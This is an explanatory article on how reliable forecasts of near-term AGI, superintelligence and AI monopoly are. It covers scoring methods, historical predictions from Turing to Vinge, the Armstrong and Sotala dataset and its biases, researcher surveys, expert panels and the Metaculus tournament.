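# How reliable are forecasts that AI will bring superintelligence or a monopoly within a few years?

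## What these forecasts claim and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions of when machines will match or surpass people at intellectual work, and sometimes of who will control those machines. Researchers have made them since the 1950s. Company heads, economists, professional forecasters and crowds on forecasting websites now make them too, and many of the predicted dates are only a few years away. Some forecasters claim both that AI far better than any human expert will arrive soon and that one company will then dominate all the others.

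Superintelligence and monopoly can each arise without the other. A US court found that Microsoft held a monopoly over operating systems for IBM-compatible personal computers, though its software was not intelligent. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, describes superintelligence without a monopoly. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained that the United States and China both end up with extremely capable AI systems, with China a few months behind, and the two sides strike a deal.

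The claims are still connected through the pace of progress. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that under steady progress a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI begins to improve itself and progress accelerates sharply, the first laboratory to reach that point could pull ahead by the equivalent of many years. So a forecaster needs one probability for superintelligence and another for monopoly given superintelligence. Someone who puts 30% on superintelligence by 2030, and 20% on monopoly if that happens, puts 6% on both.

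### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, which would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. None of these terms has a precise boundary. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside that is easy to see from the valley but has no clear edge for hikers walking into it. Superintelligence, in this comparison, is the clear air above the cloud. Ord notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already count as AGI, but he sets the bar somewhat higher.

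Surveys need a more precise definition. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider whether such machines could exist, even if nobody used them, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047.

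The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts and proven forecasters, uses a different test, set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To pass, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

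As defined, HLMI is a much harder milestone than LEAP's. It includes plumbing and surgery, and it covers every task, while LEAP exempts a tenth of them. The machine also has to be cheaper than the worker, while LEAP allows it to cost up to five times as much. Yet the median LEAP expert named 2050, three years later than the researchers' date for HLMI. This may be partly because LEAP requires a product on sale, while HLMI requires only feasibility. The respondents and the survey years also differ. And the LEAP date assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A 50% chance by 2050 on that assumption becomes roughly 40% without it.

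Comparing forecasts from the same people therefore shows how a definition affects a date more clearly than comparing different groups. Grace and colleagues also asked some of their respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which sounds like another description of HLMI. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, runs one question on "weakly general" AI and another on "general" AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which a leading AI company has when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the Automated Coder dates from Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying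 how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their AGI dates.

| Forecasters | Earlier milestone, 50% date | Later milestone, 50% date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task (HLMI): 2047 | Every occupation: 2116 | 69 years |
| Metaculus crowd, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: September 2027 | "General" AI: November 2030 | About 3 years |
| Lifland, start of 2026 | Automated Coder: early 2032 | AGI: January 2035 | About 3 years |
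| Kokotajlo, start of 2026 | Automated Coder: late 2029 | AGI: December 2030 | About 1 year |

The 69-year gap is hard to defend as a considered opinion, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains it, but they note that the occupation question followed several others about particular jobs and lacked the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. The form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years when they were given probabilities and asked for years, but within 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities.

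A forecaster could also be right about AGI arriving in 2029 but wrong by decades about superintelligence. The median researcher in the same survey gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, sets a higher standard for superintelligence in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. It must be able to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a year if given its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this will arrive less than two years after AGI, 50% for less than ten years and 75% for less than fifty.

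In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project made clear that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow development and the dates pass, the forecast will not have been tested. A forecast of what *will* happen, without that condition, would be wrong if it missed its dates for the same reason.

### Four meanings of monopoly

In American law, a firm can be a monopolist even if it has competitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition regulator, uses the word for a firm with significant and durable market power, meaning the long-term ability to raise prices or exclude competitors. Courts rarely find such power in a firm with less than half the sales in its market, and some have required a much higher share. The lead must also last, so a court is unlikely to call a firm a monopolist if new entrants could keep it in check. A little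 market power, by contrast, is very common, as the US Department of Justice observed in a 2008 report that it later withdrew. A firm may legally hold a monopoly it won with a better product, but it may not get or keep one by improper means.

Journalists and investors often use "monopoly" more simply, to mean a high market share. The usual summary measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. One seller with the whole market gives 100², or 10,000. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a leader with 70% facing three rivals with 10% each gives 5,200. The index depends on what counts as the market (chatbot users, revenue from business customers, all spending on AI) and does not measure how fast rivals could expand if the leader raised its prices.

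A natural monopoly exists where one firm can serve the whole market at a lower cost than several can. If C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, then C(a + b) is less than C(a) + C(b) for any way of splitting the output between two firms. The legal text *Single Firm Conduct* gives energy utilities as the traditional example. States have granted them exclusive territories and regulated them. An industry can have this cost structure while several firms are still competing at a loss, and a firm can dominate an industry that lacks it.

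A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, including governments. It could lead to a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. That agency need not be a company. Market data doesn't measure this kind of lead very well, because a laboratory that kept its strongest system for internal use might hold a decisive advantage without any sales from it. A firm with 80% of chatbot revenue might also have no power over anyone except its customers.

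Evidence that a forecast is true in one of these senses is therefore weak evidence that it is true in another. A forecast that "one company will win AI" could come true in the second sense but not in the other three.

### Turning a prediction into a test

Resolution criteria are written rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. For a monopoly forecast, they would have to specify the market, the measure, the threshold, the date and the source of the figures. They should also include how long the lead must last, because a 60% share in a single quarter is not durable power. Most public predictions lack such criteria, so the people who made them can argue about the outcome afterwards.

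LEAP will decide whether AGI exists by asking its own panelists, and the answer is yes if more than half agree. This is workable, but it means that members are forecasting their colleagues' future opinions along with the technology. In an earlier question, the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. It first reported the average answer, 23%, as a probability. It changed the wording after a critic objected, in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), that nobody had asked for probabilities. The critic was right, because an expert can be certain that the rapid scenario will not happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it did.

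A forecaster who names a single year may mean either the mode, which is the most likely year, or the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. For AI the median tends to be later than the mode, because the event could arrive soon but could also take many decades. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top experts, as Forethought reproduced it in March 2026, peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of the event by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

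Several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast back from 2027. The AI Futures Project complained that they were comparing an old mode with newer medians. His median date for AGI had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a smaller shift than the headlines implied.

### Scoring

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Suppose that three people forecast AGI by the end of some year, and it does not come:

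| Stated probability | Score if it does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Squaring the error makes confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and it means forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 20% and reports it expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Rounding down to "it won't happen" raises the expected score to 0.20, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25. A median date is a poor thing to grade on its own because it is a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens by then, as the 50% row shows.

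A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about a fifth of the events called 20% likely occur. Calibration can't be judged from one event, and there are few AI milestones to judge it from, many of which depend on the same underlying progress. A good record on elections or oil prices is some evidence of general forecasting skill, but AI milestones are a different kind of question.

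Scores can also mislead when the event is a one-off that has not happened yet. For example, one forecaster might say every January that there is a 10% chance of AGI that year, while a sceptic says 1%. After nine years without AGI, the sceptic has a much lower total penalty, 0.0009 against 0.09, mostly because they gave a lower probability to something that had not yet happened. If AGI arrives in the tenth year, the sceptic's penalty for that year is 0.98 and the other forecaster's is 0.81, so the sceptic finishes with the worse total, 0.98 against 0.90.

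### What one miss proves

Suppose forecaster A gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of a year, forecaster B gave it 5%, and it did not arrive. A had put 75% on that outcome and B had put 95% on it, so the evidence favours B by 0.95 to 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1. This likelihood ratio measures how much more strongly one forecaster expected the actual outcome than the other did. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour B only slightly, by about 56 to 44. It would take ten such years in a row to bring the ratio to about 10 to 1. If AGI had arrived, a single year would have favoured A by 5 to 1.

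In September 2025, the crowd answering Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) put 25% on a date no later than 10 January 2026. In July 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast had moved less than five months later. That small shift was reasonable, because the crowd had already given a 75% chance that the January date would pass without such a system. The same miss would count much more heavily against a forecaster who had said 90%. That forecaster would have given the actual outcome a 10% chance, while forecaster B, who said 5%, would have given it 95%, so the result would favour B by 9.5 to 1.

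All of this applies only to expired forecasts, those whose deadline has passed. A forecast of superintelligence by the end of 2030 is still pending in December 2026. Even if it looks unlikely, counting it as a miss now would assume that it will fail.

Leaving out pending forecasts doesn't fully solve the problem either, because hits can be counted sooner than misses. A prediction that something will happen within ten years can come true in any year, but it can't fail until the ten years are up. If half of a hundred such predictions will come true, spread evenly over the decade, the record after five years will show 25 hits and no misses, even though the final success rate will be 50%. Scorers can avoid this by grouping forecasts by deadline and counting hits and misses only after the deadline has passed. Even then, the early record will mainly cover the boldest forecasters, because they named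 the earliest dates.

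## Predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2015

Most of the deadlines in forecasts from the early decades of AI research have passed, so anyone can now check whether those forecasts came true. But many are vaguely worded, and later writers have misquoted or misdated some of the most famous ones.

### The best-known forecasts

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits could play it so well that, after five minutes of questions, a typical interrogator would correctly pick out the machine no more than 70% of the time. The storage figure was a good guess, since 10⁹ binary digits is about 125 megabytes, roughly the memory of a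 home computer in 2000. But no program of that time could play the game that well, and language models managed it only about 25 years later. Turing called his belief a conjecture, and it was not a forecast of AGI, which would require much more than success in a five-minute imitation game.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, set a much shorter deadline. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, a talk Simon gave in November 1957, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the fuller wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein reproduce, of "qualitative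 statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

The chess prediction came true after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). No computer had produced the predicted theorem by 1967 either. The other two predictions are hard to grade because they had no resolution criteria. When Simon gave the talk, a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music that a "competent judge" had told him was aesthetically interesting, so he could almost have claimed that the music prediction had already come true. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he told the philosopher William Rapaport that he considered all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again.

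Simon also said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". This was the closest he came in the talk to predicting AGI, and he gave no date.

Simon did set a deadline in another famous line, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the line to 1965, when it appeared in a book of his essays. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and face-to-face service.

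Even in that context, the forecast was still wrong. Comparative advantage concerns what each worker is *relatively* best at, so people could keep it even if machines were able to do every job. Simon predicted that machines would have that ability, though not that they would be cheaper than people at everything, as HLMI requires. In 1985 machines were still far from being able to do every job.

The statistician I. J. Good went further and forecast superintelligence. He expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at all intellectual activities, to design still better machines and set off an intelligence explosion, in which progress feeds on itself. Muehlhauser collected four of his dates:

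- In 1959 Good guessed 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" for a really useful artificial brain, which works out at 1972 to 1989.
- In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the explosion, at a cost of roughly $50 million to $5 billion.
- In 1965 he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He had drafted this paper in 1963, according to a note of his that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces.
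- In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years.

Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central date for the machine became about 15 years later, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1959. His 1965 forecast was the most careful because it included a rough probability. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, its Brier score is 0.36, where lower is better. A forecast of 90% would have scored 0.81.

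Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A generation is 25 or 30 years, so the deadline for his forecast was in the 1990s. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach attributed a bolder prediction to Minsky, that a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years and reach genius level within months after that.

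Minsky denied saying it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust Darrach. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. But Minsky's later account of his views in 1970 may not be accurate. He said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981.

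In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second and predicted from hardware trends that a $10 million supercomputer would match it by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers passed his figure well before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a critic had complained that AI enthusiasts had been promising it within thirty years for the past thirty years.

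| Forecast | Years ahead | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: machine does well at the imitation game | About 50 | About 2000 | Missed, achieved later |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 10 | 1967 | Missed, achieved in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: any work a man can do | 20 | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962: intelligence explosion | 16 | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | 35 | 2000 | Missed |
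| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | 25 to 30 | 1990s | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed): average human intelligence | 3 to 8 | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988: supercomputer equal to the brain | 22 | 2010 | Hardware arrived, human-level AI did not |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | 12 to 37 | 2030 | Pending |

Of the nine predictions, only the disputed Minsky quotation comes close to being a short-horizon forecast (one with a deadline about five years away or less). None of the nine was about monopoly.

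### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Famous forecasts are a poor sample because people remember the spectacular failures. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a much larger collection of 257 AI predictions, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

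Stuart Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. When a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, and when a forecaster gave a year with 50% probability, he used that year. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's forecast. A few forecasts concerned AI somewhat below or above human level, and he left their dates unadjusted. This coding can distort what people meant. AI Impacts, a research group that later re-examined the data, pointed out that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but the midpoint rule can put their predictions fifty years apart.

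Armstrong and Sotala found little agreement among forecasters, and experts' predictions were often fifty years apart. They also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasting. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support this, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second, that AI is always about twenty years away, had some support. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of 33 (39%) by non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala described the clustering among experts as weak evidence of a preference for that range.

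Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked just like non-expert ones, and that both looked like the 15 predictions that had already failed. The first comparison was mistaken. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, and had taken the label "expert authority" to mean that the forecaster was an expert. Moravec, Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, seems to have been counted as an expert.

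Kaj Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post but argued that the broader conclusion still held, because experts disagreed widely and many of their predictions had failed. Psychological research also suggests that people develop expertise poorly when they get little feedback, and someone who predicts that AI will arrive in twenty years gets none for most of a career.

Only forecasts with early deadlines could have failed by 2012, so the comparison with past failures doesn't show that newer forecasts will fail too, even though they predict human-level AI within about as many years.

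### Who gets into the record

Armstrong sorted the forecasters by occupation again, and the groups differed clearly. The table combines his new percentages, which Grace published, with median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. "AGI researchers" are people working specifically on general AI.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
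|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The last column covers only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, and six people in each remaining group. Still, the order is what one would expect if optimists are more likely to enter a field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this effect could make forecasts from AGI researchers up to about two decades too early. The gap could also exist because AGI researchers know something others don't, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

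Early dates are also more likely to get into print. Someone who expects AI in ten years has a reason to write a book about it, and a publisher has a reason to buy it, while someone who expects it in a century may never mention it. People who compile predictions can add to this bias. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, the original dataset recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. By comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, AI Impacts estimated that these biases shift the median prediction by less than a decade.

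AI Impacts also cleaned the data. It removed duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and survey results that had counted as one prediction each, and it added some forecasts that the original search had missed. This reduced the 95 entries to 65, but Armstrong's median date stayed at 2030. Forecasts made before 2000 mostly put human-level AI as far away as later forecasts did. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, all of which put it less than 30 years away, the overall median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, so the early forecasters probably were unusually optimistic.

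In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts judged AI forecasts less reliable than many other kinds, but "still potentially fairly informative". Together, the selection effects it found would justify moving a typical published date a decade or two later, but not ignoring it.

### Whether the hype kept repeating

To check the common argument that current AI forecasts are just the latest of many waves of hype, Muehlhauser read histories of the field and traced many published predictions to their original sources. He found one period, from 1956 to about 1973, in which prominent researchers expected something like HLMI within a few decades. The 1980s boom was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. The dataset contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec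 and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

AI researchers in the 1980s were also more cautious than the story implies. They coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where senior scientists warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster.

Even in the first period, extreme optimism was far from universal. Most early AI publications gave no timeline. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work together for perhaps 15 years before machines could do much military thinking alone, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

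The best evidence of typical opinion in the field is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. About a quarter were therefore badly wrong by 1992, while the largest group expected it after 2022. Hardly anyone quotes the survey, although it covered roughly ten times as many people as the six early predictions in the dataset.

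Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He thought he might have if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he expected to end up closer to Shannon. He acknowledged that this is a guess made with hindsight, and his search for old forecasts was not systematic. His main finding was that the failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s came from a small circle of colleagues, some of whom believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. As evidence for a base rate, these failures are therefore closer to one shared mistake than to half a dozen independent ones.

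### Predictions that were too pessimistic

Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its date can prove too early but not too late. Armstrong's own entry in the dataset is a 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he disowned in *AI timeline prediction data*. Only the arrival of AI could have proved him wrong by now. The lack of failed pessimists in the record is therefore no evidence that pessimists forecast better. If AGI arrives in 2030, the median date from AI researchers in the table above will be 21 years too late.

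Narrower claims can already be checked, and some sceptics got them wrong. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translating between languages takes intuition and that computers cannot have it. Computers now translate well between most major languages.

The usual example is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Dreyfus lost a chess game to a program called Mac Hack in 1967, but it is doubtful that he had earlier declared, as the popular story claims, that no computer would ever play good chess. He maintained that he had only described how badly the programs of 1965 played. Muehlhauser, who read the report, thought most of its criticisms of 1960s methods were correct, and warned that many later accounts misrepresent it. Dreyfus was partly to blame for the confusion, because he often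 wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day.

### How much of this applies to forecasts of a few years

The record from this period is good evidence against trusting a confident date just because an eminent researcher gave it. It is weaker evidence about forecasts with deadlines three or five years away, because it contains few of them. Even ten-year forecasts are scarce. Armstrong and Sotala mention a 2011 forecast that AI would replace scientists and other thinking professions within a decade, which did not happen.

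The 65 cleaned predictions are also less varied than they may appear because, by Muehlhauser's count, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012.

A forecast's reliability also depends on its method. Many of the early forecasters relied on intuition. Those who extrapolated hardware, like Moravec, could at least measure a trend, but they assumed that enough computing power would produce intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala said this treated AI as a matter of "grind", or steady work and money, when it might also need new insights, whose timing is much harder to predict. They compared this to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such major problems will be solved.

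Forecasters today can argue that they have better evidence, since they can test systems that already do a wide range of intellectual work. That difference is real, but Simon also thought he had new evidence. He based his ten-year predictions on how fast the field was moving and on programs that proved theorems, played checkers and learned to recognise letters. The programs were real, but they were weak evidence of how far away general intelligence was. To avoid having their predictions discounted for the same reason, forecasters now have to show that the abilities they measure lead to AGI, which skill at chess did not.

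## Surveys, tournaments and expert panels

Most of the early predictions came from a few prominent people who chose their own wording. Since 2016, several organisations have put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of people and recorded the answers as dates or probabilities. Many of the questions concern test scores or company revenue a year or two ahead, so some of the answers can already be checked against outcomes.

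### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys covers researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, it had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The organisers choose whom to ask, which avoids most of the bias that comes from people deciding whether to publish a prediction. In 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 authors, and 15% answered.

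Some bias remains because people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than others to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. A fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within five years. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

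| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task (HLMI) | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the last two. The organisers also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors from the old and new venues. Researchers therefore seem to have changed their minds, and a date that can move by thirteen years after one eventful year was never very precise.

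Researchers' forecasts for specific tasks have moved in both directions. The 2016 survey included 18 tasks, and later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for most tasks moved earlier, but only by a year on average.

For forecasts of a few years, the most relevant figure is the date by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 10% chance of arriving, which the combined forecast in 2023 put at 2027. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that forecast will get a Brier score of only 0.01, where 0 is perfect.

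### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

The 69-year gap between the two dates in 2023 could have come from the way the researchers fitted and averaged the curves. The unprocessed answers show that it did not. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers to each version of the question:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
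|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The organisers assigned people to the questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions and not from the people who answered them. One difference is that only the occupation group had to think of a hard case first. Before answering the question about all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could do and gave a date for that.

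This may make the occupation date more trustworthy, because respondents had considered some of the obstacles, or less trustworthy, because someone who has just given a very late date for one difficult job may simply repeat it.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress forward gave a third estimate, with a median of 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for all occupations, but it concerns only each respondent's own area and assumes that the rate stays constant.

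Tom Adamczewski treats the two questions as measurements of the same opinion and combines them. His median date is 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is later than the original analysis's 2047 partly because he used the median of the researchers' probabilities for each year, while the original used the mean. If three researchers say 2%, 5% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 29%. Adamczewski says he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

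He is much more confident that reports of the survey should show how widely researchers disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of human-level AI by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. The survey therefore does not support statements such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s". He also found that people quote the HLMI date far more often than the occupation date, so the public mostly hears the earlier date.

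### The forecast for mathematics

The surveys also covered narrower milestones, and one of these forecasts is now well known for being wrong. AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The estimate in the 2023 survey was 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a median of about 2054 for the December 2024 survey.

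AI solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis followed by late November. The researchers' median forecast, made less than two years earlier, was about 28 years too late. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the problems that AI systems helped to resolve that year. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a breakthrough whose date nobody can sensibly predict.

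Members of the LEAP panel did better, though their question was easier because it also counted substantial help from AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the experts' forecast as 60% by 2040, which now has a Brier score of 0.16. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave about 81%, which scores 0.04, and another quarter gave only 30%, which scores 0.49.

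The solution came sooner than even the 60% forecast implied, since that forecast amounts to about 6% a year when spread evenly over fifteen years. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a panel member, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

This milestone was one of 39 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2023, and people talk about it because the outcome was so surprising, so it isn't a fair sample of the survey. A researcher whose median was 2054 could also have given a 10% chance of it happening by 2026. But the miss weakens the case for relying on AI researchers' intuition about which problems are decades away.

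### The Metaculus tournament

Tournament organisers try to ask questions they can score within a few years. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for good forecasts. The deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023) compared these answers with the platform's combined forecasts in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

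Javier Prieto checked the crowd's forecasts for bias by finding the percentile at which each true value fell. For example, a true value was at the 30th percentile if the crowd had given a 30% chance to lower values. If a crowd is unbiased and well calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Over all 69 questions, they were close enough to even that Prieto found no evidence of bias.

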